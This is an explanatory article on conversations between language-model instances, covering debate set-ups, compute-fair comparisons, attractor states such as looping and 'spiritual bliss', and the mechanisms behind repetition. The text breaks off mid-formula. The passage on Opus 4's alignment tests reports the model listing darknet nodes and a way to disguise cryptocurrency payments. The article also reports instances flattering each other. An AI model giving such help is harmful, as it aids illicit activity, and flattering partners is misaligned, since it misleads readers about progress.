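# Can Language Models Reach New Results by Talking to Each Other, and Why Do Their Conversations Loop?

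## What is a dialogue between model instances, and what would count as a new result?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a passage. It can write answers, essays, proofs and code by adding likely words one after another. Most people encounter such a model in conversation, where a person types and the model replies. A second running copy of the model can take the person's place, and the two copies can then exchange messages without anyone typing after the opening line.

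Some researchers build these dialogues to observe a model's habits when no one directs it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found, for instance, that each model's conversations settle into their own patterns, called attractor states. Other researchers hope that several copies will reach results that one copy would not, by finding each other's mistakes or dividing the work. This hope has some basis, since a group of about 10,000 communicating copies resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. But to judge whether communication was responsible for such a result, one has to know what a "copy" is and what "new" means.

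### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context is all the text it can read at a given moment, including instructions, earlier messages and the reply it has written so far. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one of the four at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

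A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities are those just given. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering τ to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Raising τ to 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. By convention, a temperature of zero means that the program always takes the most likely token. Jurafsky and Martin note that text written this way tends to be generic and repetitive. Users cannot always change the temperature; according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

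The model computes the scores using its weights, which are numbers fixed during training. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt changes "just the context and the activations in the network", not the weights. Activations are the intermediate values of the calculation.

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own conversation history. Two instances of the same model share the same weights and the knowledge stored in them, so their outputs can differ only because of context or random sampling.

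Chance is harder to remove than the formula suggests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. A busy server processes many requests together, the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, and that order affects how the results are rounded. When the company's engineers rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Such small differences matter in a dialogue because each chosen word becomes part of the context for everything after it.

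### How to wire a self-dialogue

A self-dialogue is a conversation between instances of the same model. Setting one up takes little more than bookkeeping. Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, in which the label "user" marks the person's turns and "assistant" the model's own. A system prompt, a standing instruction, usually comes before them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's guide for programmers, explains that by default the service keeps nothing between requests, so the calling program has to send the whole history each time. It adds that earlier assistant messages need not have come from the model at all. A program can therefore write both sides of the history as it likes, and a self-dialogue makes use of this:

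1. The program starts two histories, one for instance A and one for instance B, each with a system prompt.
2. It enters an opening line in A's history under the label "user" and calls the model.
3. It files the reply twice, as "assistant" in A's history and as "user" in B's.
4. It calls the model with B's history and files the new reply as "assistant" for B and as "user" for A.
5. It returns to A, whose history now holds three messages, and continues until a stopping rule applies.

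Each instance sees its own turns labelled as the assistant's and the other instance's turns labelled as the user's. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) swapped these labels at every turn to generate 2,000 ten-turn conversations for each model and persona, which they used to train a model's character. Their system prompt told the model that the user was another instance of itself. Without that notice, the model could not tell from the format whether the user was another instance or a person.

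The labels matter because developers train chat models to treat text labeled "user" as a request. In a self-dialogue, both models are assistants, and neither has a request to make unless the designer gives one of them the role of user.

Resending the history with each call also makes long conversations expensive, because the amount of text the model reads grows with the square of the conversation's length. If all messages are equally long, generating 60 of them requires the model to read about 1,770 messages' worth of earlier text. Providers can reduce the cost by storing text they have already processed.

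### Four arrangements

In a free conversation, the instances have no task. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case in which two instances of one model, given the same open-ended system prompt, exchange 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". Because there is no goal to steer the conversation, any pattern that appears comes from the model and the framing.

In one kind of debate, the instances answer a set question. In the version tested in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), two instances answer independently and then criticise each other's answers, and another call to the model writes a final answer based on the answers and criticisms. "Debate" can also mean arguing assigned sides of an issue that has no correct answer. Ko and Geiping had one instance support a controversial policy and the other oppose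 it for 20 turns. They ran these debates between instances of one model and, as mixed dialogues, between different models. Debates of this second kind can show how instances influence each other, but not whether debate improves accuracy.

In a writer-critic system, one instance drafts, another looks for faults, and the writer revises. In a planner-worker system, one instance divides the task and others carry out the pieces. Tran and Kiela used a chain in which a planner splits a question into ordered steps, each worker passes its result to the next, and a last call combines the results. Designers mix these forms freely. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes any such system as a graph whose arrows show which instance can read whose output. Most systems settle on an answer by majority vote, a judge instance's ruling, or consensus, and almost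 all stop after a fixed number of rounds so that they cannot run forever.

Any of the four can run either as a closed loop, in which nothing enters from outside after the conversation begins, or with access to the world. Some of the systems in Tillmann's review let instances use a web browser or run programs. This access allows an external check, meaning a test that does not depend on a model's opinion. A critic that reads a piece of code and calls it correct adds only an opinion drawn from the same weights, while running the code may show that both instances are wrong. A success with tools is therefore weak evidence of what conversation alone can do.

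### Three meanings of "new"

A result is new within the conversation if no earlier message contained it, which one can check by reading the transcript. This standard is easy to meet. Because the program draws tokens at random, almost every reply contains some new wording, and even an idea that is new to the conversation may already appear in many textbooks.

A result can also be better than what one instance produces with equal compute, meaning the same number of tokens or calls. A transcript cannot establish this, because the claim depends on what would have happened without the exchange. Testing it requires a second experiment in which the instances do not communicate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposed standard for such comparisons, counts a method as communication if any call to the model takes the output of a separate line of work as input. By this definition a debate is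 communication, but one instance reasoning at length is not, and neither are twenty independent answers followed by a majority vote.

The fair opponent of a debate is larger than it may seem. Suppose K instances answer a question over T rounds, and in each round after the first every instance rereads the question and the others' latest answers. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation the tokens spent would buy

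k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of the answer in the combined length of question and answer. With five instances, two rounds and answers as long as the question, k is 20. Ten of these correspond to the ten replies in the debate, and the other ten pay for reading. Comparing this debate with one answer from one instance would credit conversation with whatever nineteen extra attempts can achieve.

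Comparisons can seldom match every resource exactly, so *PACE* sets separate conditions for showing a gain and for ruling one out. A group shows a gain only if it beats a method that had at least as many resources. A gain is ruled out if the group fails to beat a method that used no more resources than it did. The paper applies this rule to results that Choi and colleagues obtained on 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a two-round debate among five instances 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote over five answers 74.7 per cent. The vote used the answers that the debaters had given before they read one another's, so it needed fewer resources than the debate, and the rule therefore rules out a gain from debating.

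Whether two token budgets are equal also depends on which tokens are counted. Tran and Kiela hold constant the number of tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. Their count therefore omits much of the computation needed to read other instances' messages, which a count of all tokens would include.

Finally, a result can be new to the world, meaning that nobody had found or published it before. To establish this, someone has to search the literature and check that the result is correct. It doesn't matter how much computing the result took or whether the instances needed one another to reach it.

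Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a group outscores a single instance on exam questions in a fair comparison, it has shown a benefit at equal compute, but the examiners already knew the answers. A group could also prove a theorem that no one had proved, even though one instance with the same budget would have proved it too. And a free conversation may keep producing phrases that are new to that conversation without outperforming a single instance or reaching a result that no one had reached before.

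### CAMEL, an early attempt

In 2023 Li, Hammoud and colleagues, in *CAMEL*, asked whether a second instance could replace the person who steers a model through a task. A human supplied a rough idea and two roles. In their main example the idea was a program for trading shares, and the roles were a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate call to a model made the idea specific: the program should follow comments about a share on social media and trade according to their mood. From then on the trader, called the "AI user", issued instructions, and the programmer, called the "AI assistant", carried them out. Both were instances of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. If Mₜ stands for all pairs of instruction and solution up to step t, the loop was

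Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ), Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

At each turn, the user instance wrote an instruction based on the conversation history, and the assistant instance wrote a solution based on the history and that instruction. The new pair was then added to the history. An optional critic, either a model or a person, could choose between proposals. Pairing each of 50 user roles with each of 50 assistant roles, with ten tasks per pairing, produced 25,000 conversations.

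Li and colleagues compared the outcomes of 100 conversations between two model instances with single answers from gpt-3.5-turbo. In 453 human judgements, the conversation's outcome won 76.3 per cent of the time and the single answer 10.4 per cent, with the rest drawn. However, each conversation used more compute than a single answer. GPT-4, a stronger model, also condensed each conversation into the final text that the judges read, while the single answers had no such help. The results therefore show that people preferred the product of the whole procedure, but not how much the exchange between the two instances contributed.

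The failures that the paper lists have remained more relevant than its win rate. Sometimes the roles flipped, and the assistant gave instructions and the user followed them. Sometimes the assistant merely repeated the instruction it had received. It also produced what the paper calls flake replies, which promised work ("I will...") without doing any. Some conversations fell into endless loops in which the two instances repeatedly thanked each other or said goodbye.

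The remedies were instructions and stopping rules. The system prompts told each instance never to flip roles and required the assistant to end every solution by requesting the next instruction. The user instance had a marker for declaring the task complete, because without one the instances might keep saying goodbye forever. The program ended a conversation if the assistant gave an instruction, if the user instance gave none for three rounds, or once it reached 40 messages. Some loops continued even after the instances wrote that they were stuck.

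## What do two instances do when they are left to talk freely?

Some of CAMEL's instances thanked each other endlessly even though they had a task. Later researchers deliberately gave two instances no task, only an opening line or an open-ended instruction, and let them talk for a few dozen messages with no outside input. Most of these conversations started coherently and then narrowed. Some ended with a single sentence repeated over and over, and others with praise of cosmic unity, increasingly detailed rulebooks, or repeated goodbyes.

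### How often the text repeats

The simplest experiment used base models, which have learned only to continue text and have not had the further training that developers use to make chat models. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two of them, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 (12 billion weights) and Llama 2 13B (13 billion), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*.

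Each run of this mixed dialogue began with a seed sentence. Mistral wrote a continuation, Llama continued Mistral's text, and the two alternated until each had written 25 times. The temperature was 0.7, and each output was limited to 50 tokens, or about two or three sentences. Neither model received instructions, and each read only what the other had just written. There were 50 seeds: ten each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels, and ten written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

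Maiti and colleagues read the transcripts by hand and found that 35 of the 50 runs fell into repetition, some early and some only in the last few turns. One run began with a remark that there was something odd about train stations at night. The first reply described stations as places of meeting and parting. The text later moved on to coffee shops in New Orleans, New York and Los Angeles, and ended in a list of local places the speaker likes to visit: the grocery store, the pharmacy, the post office, the library, the bank. The other 15 runs did not loop, though some of them switched abruptly to computer code or columns of numbers.

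Maiti and colleagues tracked the narrowing by measuring how far each output lay from the one before. Their clearest measure was the distance between the outputs' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This distance usually dropped sharply when a loop began and then stayed low. They also built an automatic detector that reports a loop when the distance stays below a cutoff for three steps in a row. They chose the cutoffs to match their own labels, so the detector does not independently confirm the count of 35.

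The design limits what the count means for chat models. A 50-token cap often stops a reply in mid-sentence, so the other model receives a fragment, and a model given half a list is likely to continue the list. Each model saw only the latest output, so neither had the earlier turns that would reveal a repetition. The experiment also had no run in which one model continued its own text, so it cannot show whether the second model sped up or delayed the repetition.

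Chat models can fall into the same kind of loop while they are still in training. In February 2026 a researcher ran 30-turn conversations between instances of many chat models. The stated system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", and each model received five opening lines, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" Some runs used Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes copies saved at successive points in training.

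The first stage of Olmo's chat training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate example answers. After 1,000 steps, two instances sent each other the same list of assistant services, followed by a growing chain of postscripts. After 6,000 steps, all five conversations had become verbatim loops, many of them polite offers of help. The next stage trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and conversations after it were more varied. One produced a programming tutorial, and another a fantasy story whose plot kept advancing. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, rewards outputs that pass a test. Early in that stage the instances discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of the five conversations had shrunk to brief statements of calm, in which the instances said they were listening, waiting or present. The finished models showed no single pattern,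 although some of their conversations ended in repeated farewells.

File compression gives a rough measure of this repetition, because a compression program shrinks a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. The February files from Trinity Large, a model made by Arcee, shrank by a factor of 57. The factor was 34 for Llama 3.3 70B, 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and between 10 and 12 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For Olmo models, it ranged from 17 to 57 after supervised fine-tuning, and was 16 or 17 for those that had also learned from pairs of answers.

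These compression ratios agree with the transcripts, but small differences between them mean little, because four files from the same Olmo checkpoint ranged from 17 to 54. Longer files also tend to compress better, which may explain why the mixed dialogues in the collection shrank by a factor of only three or four. A compression program also largely misses repetition that uses different words.

### What each model's conversations turn into

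In the February runs, each of the leading chat models behaved in roughly the same way across all five openings. Instances of GPT-5.2 turned almost any subject into the design of a procedure. In one conversation they drew up a "Growth Contract" for choosing career projects and revised it through numbered versions. The contract needed details of a person's job, and the instances asked each other for them, but neither had a job to describe. Eventually one filled in "engineering" and continued. Instances of Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, drifted into strings of invented jargon.

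Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 had something closer to an argument. One described itself as a tool that is most valuable when applied to a problem. The other called this modesty a deflection and asked whether anything without a stake in the outcome can be honest. After several turns of self-examination, they agreed the conversation had reached its natural end and sent each other blank messages.

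Five conversations per model can suggest a habit but are too few to show how common it is. In one Opus 4.5 conversation, an instance said it had been a human facilitator all along, which the researcher saw only once. The message began with a label for a human's turn, so the model may have started continuing the transcript as a document. The Opus 4.5 instances also appear to have known at once that both were AI systems. The stated system prompt would not have told them this, so those runs may have used a different one.

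Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published larger samples. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes self-dialogues that began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, messages made of emoji, or empty space that stood for silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model for it.

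The vocabulary was similar across 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

Ko and Geiping, describing earlier work, apply the figure of 90 per cent to the whole progression from philosophy to symbols. Anthropic gave that figure only for the first phase, the turn to consciousness, and wrote "most" for the spiritual ending. The 90 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often a conversation reaches the end state.

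Opus 4 also entered the bliss state in automated alignment tests that gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. It did so within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions, so having a task evidently made the state much less common but did not prevent it. In one test meant to draw out dangerous behaviour, Opus 4 began by listing darknet nodes and a method of disguising cryptocurrency payments, and ended with lines about a gateless gate and with single East Asian characters, including one for emptiness. Anthropic had seen no other comparable state.

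Anthropic's later models make consciousness their main topic less often. For its April 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had each of several models talk to another instance of itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns, prompted with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the exchange was a performance, and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, typically about whether it has experiences.

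The endings also changed. Of the conversations of Opus 4.1, a model of the same generation as Opus 4, 32 per cent ended in celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capital letters. Anthropic did not find this ending in any model from the 4.5 generation onward. Instead, 66 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57 per cent of Opus 4.6's ended in exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55 per cent ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, and was 37 for Mythos Preview.

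An attractor state is a property of a particular trained model, and a new version can have a different one. The lack of direction persisted across versions. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but this structure faded within a few turns. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nor its *System Card* (2026) on their 5.1 versions has a section on open-ended self-dialogue, so it is unclear whether conversations between the newer models settle into a different attractor state or none at all.

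### How distinct the habits are

The endings of free conversations are hard to compare across models because the topics differ too. In the debates already described, Ko and Geiping used the same 20 controversial issues for every model, and both instances received reasons for their assigned sides. They turned every reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected how a model argued more than what it argued about. They then looked at the final replies, or endpoints.

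If each model has its own attractor state, its endpoints should cluster in a region, which Ko and Geiping call a basin. Their basin separation score for a model A is

S(A) = min d²(A, B) / W(A), taken over all other models B

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that the distance from A to the nearest other model exceeds the spread of A's own endpoints. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

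No model could have failed this test, however. Multiplying out the squares gives

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²

where μ(A) and μ(B) are the two centres. Dividing by W(A) leaves 1 plus a quantity that cannot be negative. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would each score 2 against the other, and four of the eight models scored below 2. A low score does not prove that two basins overlap, because it can also arise when the nearest rival's endpoints are tightly bunched. But a score above 1 is no evidence of separate basins.

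The better evidence is how the conversations develop. Plotted in two dimensions, their trajectories start in a shared region and gradually separate by model. To check whether this was an effect of telling the instances to disagree, Ko and Geiping reran the self-dialogues with both instances in the neutral role of "discussant", and the conversations still separated by model. They also repeated selected debates three times with different random draws, and these ended in comparable regions. These results don't show what would happen after turn 20, so the conversations may only be passing through these regions.

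Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each reply from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreement and flattery, which gives some idea of what the basins contain. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, scoring 0.331 against 0.116 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Anthropic also found, in a different set-up, that Haiku 4.5 mostly talks about the conversation. Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most. Nemotron's instances scored 0.837 for agreement and only 0.028 for rebuttal, even though they were in a debate.

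In the self-dialogues, each model's opinions levelled off at its own position rather than moving to an extreme. Ko and Geiping tracked this by having the neutral discussants fill in a questionnaire after each turn. Grok supported the proposals more than the other models did, and Haiku stayed below the midpoint of the five-point scale.

### When the partners are different models

Two different models end up closer together, on average, when they debate each other than when each talks to itself. Ko and Geiping measured the distance between the two models' endpoints in both settings. Across 17 pairings, the distance was smaller in the mixed debates by an average of 23.6 per cent. It was 68.0 per cent smaller for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, and 1.3 per cent larger for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

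To see which partner had moved, they drew a line from A's self-dialogue endpoint, s(A), to B's, s(B), and measured how far along it A ended up after talking with B. If m is A's endpoint in the mixed debate, the pull on A is

α = (m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / ‖s(B) − s(A)‖²

A value of 0 means A did not move toward its partner, and a value of 1 means it moved the whole way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665. Haiku also moved less than each of its five partners. The difference was 0.538 with Nemotron but only 0.042 with Qwen 3.5.

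Chance variation in s(A) inflates these averages because it affects both the movement and the direction along which it is measured, so α would be above zero even if B had no influence. The shrinking distance between partners does not have this bias, so it is stronger evidence that the models affect each other. The finding that GPT-4.1 nano is the most pliable model rests on only one of the 17 pairings, in which its partner was a closely related model. Models also moved off the line between the two endpoints, by an average of 73 to 89 per cent of the line's length, so a mixed dialogue is not simply a blend of two self-dialogues.

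According to the trait scores, partners of Claude Haiku began to comment on the conversation more than they did among themselves, and partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering. The opinions of Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted toward neutral whichever side they had been given. GPT models assigned to oppose a policy sometimes ended up supporting it, while Grok kept its strong support throughout.

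Pairing a model with a different one did not always keep the conversation grounded. In a free conversation from February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called "synchroil", which was supposed to mark the moment when two AI systems recognise each other. They wrote a covenant in its honour, performed a rite and composed a message meant to spread it to other models. Sonnet then wrote that the exchange had begun to feed on its own outputs and proposed stopping. Grok agreed, but the two kept sending each other identical lines of symbols.

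### Four patterns in the transcripts

The behaviours in these experiments fall into four patterns: verbatim loops, escalation, mutual praise and endless farewells. Each pattern describes part of a conversation rather than a type of model, and one conversation can go through several.

**Verbatim loops** are the easiest to recognise, because a program can find them by comparing strings. They can occur even with a capable model and a substantive topic. Two instances of GPT-5.2, asked to talk about climbing, discussed why a route of a given grade is harder in one gym than in another. They wrote a short reply for someone who complains about this, made it friendlier to strangers, then shortened it. Once they had nothing left to improve, both repeatedly sent "Grades are local" and a matching second line.

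In semantic collapse, the wording can change considerably while the messages add as little as exact repetition would. In a run with GPT-4o, one instance wrote a six-step plan for consulting the people affected by AI in schools. The other returned the same six steps with longer headings and a few more groups to consult. Both messages ended by offering to explore further. A string comparison would still classify the second message as new.

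In **escalation**, each message expands some feature of the previous one. The feature may be emotional, as in the spiritual bliss state, but GPT-5.2's numbered contracts also escalated, by adding rules. When one instance of Grok played a bored office worker who needed help with a spreadsheet, the conversation began as ordinary advice, then gradually took in fantasy football, a video game, beer and a tattoo, until both sides were writing largely in capitals. Escalation can keep producing combinations of words and images that nobody has made before. "Synchroil" may well have been one, but it didn't answer any question.

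Unlike escalation, **mutual praise** is about the partner or the conversation itself. It was the middle phase of Opus 4's self-dialogues, and Ko and Geiping's trait scores suggest that it spreads from one partner to the other. Praise contains few claims to dispute, so the other instance has little to respond with except more praise. It is also the pattern most likely to mislead someone skimming a transcript for progress, because instances may congratulate each other on a breakthrough after they have stopped adding anything.

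**Endless farewells** begin when both instances treat the conversation as finished but the program keeps asking for replies. Two instances of Olmo kept wishing each other calm harbours, kind winds and guiding stars in slightly different words. In one conversation, two instances of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to end the conversation. One promised to let the other's next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and declared its own message the last word, but the exchange continued with a turtle emoji. Instances of Opus 4.5 said goodbye again even after noticing that their silence had become part of the routine.

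This last pattern depends largely on the set-up. When Anthropic let instances of Opus 4 end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, as in the longer runs, but they typically stopped before reaching the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence.

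## Why does self-dialogue loop and collapse?

Base models fall into loops without any chat training, so part of the cause must be how language models continue text. But that alone cannot explain why Opus 4 drifted into spiritual language while GPT-5.2 drew up contracts. Researchers have proposed four main causes: repetition that reinforces itself, small biases that grow as instances answer each other, training to assist a user when the conversation has none, and the lack of outside input or a stopping point. These causes can act together, and each explains some patterns better than others.

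### Repetition makes more repetition likely

Once a passage has appeared in a model's context, the model is usually more likely to produce it again. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The probability of a phrase rose with each repetition, which they called a "positive feedback loop". This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, even when they picked the words at random.

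Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect token by token. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it contexts in which one sentence appeared up to 100 times, and compared each token's probability with its probability in the first copy of the sentence. In "I love oranges. I love oranges", for example, they compared the second "oranges" with the first. After one repetition, the probability had risen for more than 90 per cent of tokens. It kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off. The model can hardly have learned this from repeated sentences in the articles, since only about 0.02 per cent of sentences there repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy names and set phrases, where copying is often right, and then did the same with whole sentences.

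The probability rose faster for ordinary sentences than for strings of random words, because sentences that start out more likely reinforce themselves more. A model's own output is mostly text to which it gives a high probability, and in a self-dialogue the partner's messages come from the same weights. The whole conversation is therefore the kind of text that reinforces itself most, whereas a person's messages would contain more that the model would not have written.

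### Circuits that copy

Researchers have found a mechanism inside models that copies in this way. It relies on attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B:

1. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it. At C, it records B.
2. When the model reaches the second B, a head in a later layer looks for a position where the record says B, and finds C.
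3. This later head, called an induction head, raises the probability that C comes next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this copying and argues that they also support much broader kinds of learning from context. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), experiments that remove these heads confirm their role in small models, but the mechanism is more complex in large ones.

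Induction heads seem to join a verbatim loop only after it has begun, when each new copy gives them another match. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia, a family of small open models, the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most likely next token. The text became repetitive in 82 per cent of cases. They then compared these spontaneous loops with loops they provoked by putting the same passage in the prompt twice. Two heads supported repetition in both settings, but in the spontaneous loops they reached full strength only around the second cycle, when the context contained something to copy. Many other heads each contributed a little from the start, and the model already assigned a high probability to its next token.

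Other attempts to tie repetition to induction heads have had mixed results. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares the layers in which certain neurons respond to repetition with the layers that contain induction heads. The layers match in Gemma 2B but not clearly in Pythia or Llama. A LessWrong post describes ablating (switching off) induction heads in GPT-2, after which the model repeated itself more over short stretches. If these heads were the main cause of repetition, it should have repeated itself less.

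### What starts a loop

Copying can't explain the first repetition, so another process has to produce it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this process in models that write out long intermediate working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its attempts at problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate, looped in 4 per cent. The small model looped in 51 per cent of its attempts at hard problems and 13 per cent at easy ones.

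Pipis and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose the training examples take a step back with probability p and otherwise take the one step that makes progress. Stepping back is easy to learn because it is always the same move. The correct step forward varies, and the model cannot tell it apart from n − 1 wrong ones. The probabilities that best fit the examples are then

P(step back) = p, P(correct step forward) = (1 − p)/n

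With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step has a probability of 0.14 and the step back has a probability of 0.3. A program that always takes the most likely step will therefore go back every time, even though the examples moved forward 70 per cent of the time. When Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a path-finding puzzle with these values, it mostly moved back and forth between the first two positions. It found the goal in 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

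Something similar may happen in conversation. A model can always thank its partner, restate the plan or offer more help, but a worthwhile new point is hard to find. Pipis and colleagues did not test dialogue, but one of their traces resembles the conversations about climbing and school policy. OpenThinker3 derived the same fact several times in different words, then repeated a single statement until it ran out of space. QwQ-32B made progress when it continued the text from just before the final loop, so the loop depended on the model as well as the context.

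Training data may determine how strongly a loop reinforces itself. In the path-finding experiment, the probability of stepping back stayed roughly constant during a loop. But when one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, that probability rose toward 1 as the loop continued. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) likewise found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and repetition in output.

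Yet training text and size together don't determine whether a model gets stuck repeating itself. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, with only the last two tokens visible to the model. Pythia 160M ended up repeating one token forever from 43 per cent of the starts, and GPT-Neo 125M from 5 per cent, although the two are similar in size and were trained on the same collection of texts. Putting just nine tokens in front can change such results, so they can't be used to predict how a conversation will go.

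### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a simple version of semantic collapse by asking a model to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each call contained only the latest version. The wording usually began to alternate between two forms rather than drifting further from the original. In GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, for example, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then "acts as a protection", then "serves as a safeguard" again.

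They scored this alternation over M rounds as

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) for i = 3, ..., M

where Tᵢ is the i-th version and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled so that 0 means they are identical. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. For English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

The version from two rounds earlier was no longer in the context, so copying from context cannot explain these cycles. Wang and colleagues point out that if one sentence paraphrases another, the second also paraphrases the first. A model that gives a few wordings much higher probability than the rest can therefore alternate between the top two. When the researchers showed the model the last two versions and asked for one that differed from both, the cycle lengthened to three versions. Keeping the most probable of ten candidates at each step did make cycles more likely.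 But the alternation continued when different models took turns, so different models seem to give high probability to some of the same wordings.

The GPT-4o conversation in which a six-step plan came back with longer headings was close to a chain of paraphrases. But most replies are not paraphrases. An answer usually does not lead back to its question, and an escalating conversation does not return to an earlier point. Self-reinforcement also cannot explain the choice of topic, since it can make any sentence repeat.

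### Small biases that grow

Scott Alexander offers an explanation for the topic in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He starts with an example from image generation. When people had ChatGPT reproduce a photograph, then repeatedly reproduce its latest copy, the figures eventually turned into grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suspects that ChatGPT has a slight bias toward showing ethnic diversity, which would be barely noticeable in one picture but accumulates with every copy.

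Alexander suggests, as "just a theory", that Claude has a similar slight bias toward spiritual topics. Anthropic presumably trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and he thinks the character that best fits this description is "kind of a hippie". The bias would not show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but two instances in conversation could each strengthen it a little until they talked about nothing else.

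Some arithmetic shows how little bias the theory needs. If a trait has strength s₀ at the start and each turn multiplies it by r, its strength after t turns is

sₜ = s₀ × rᵗ

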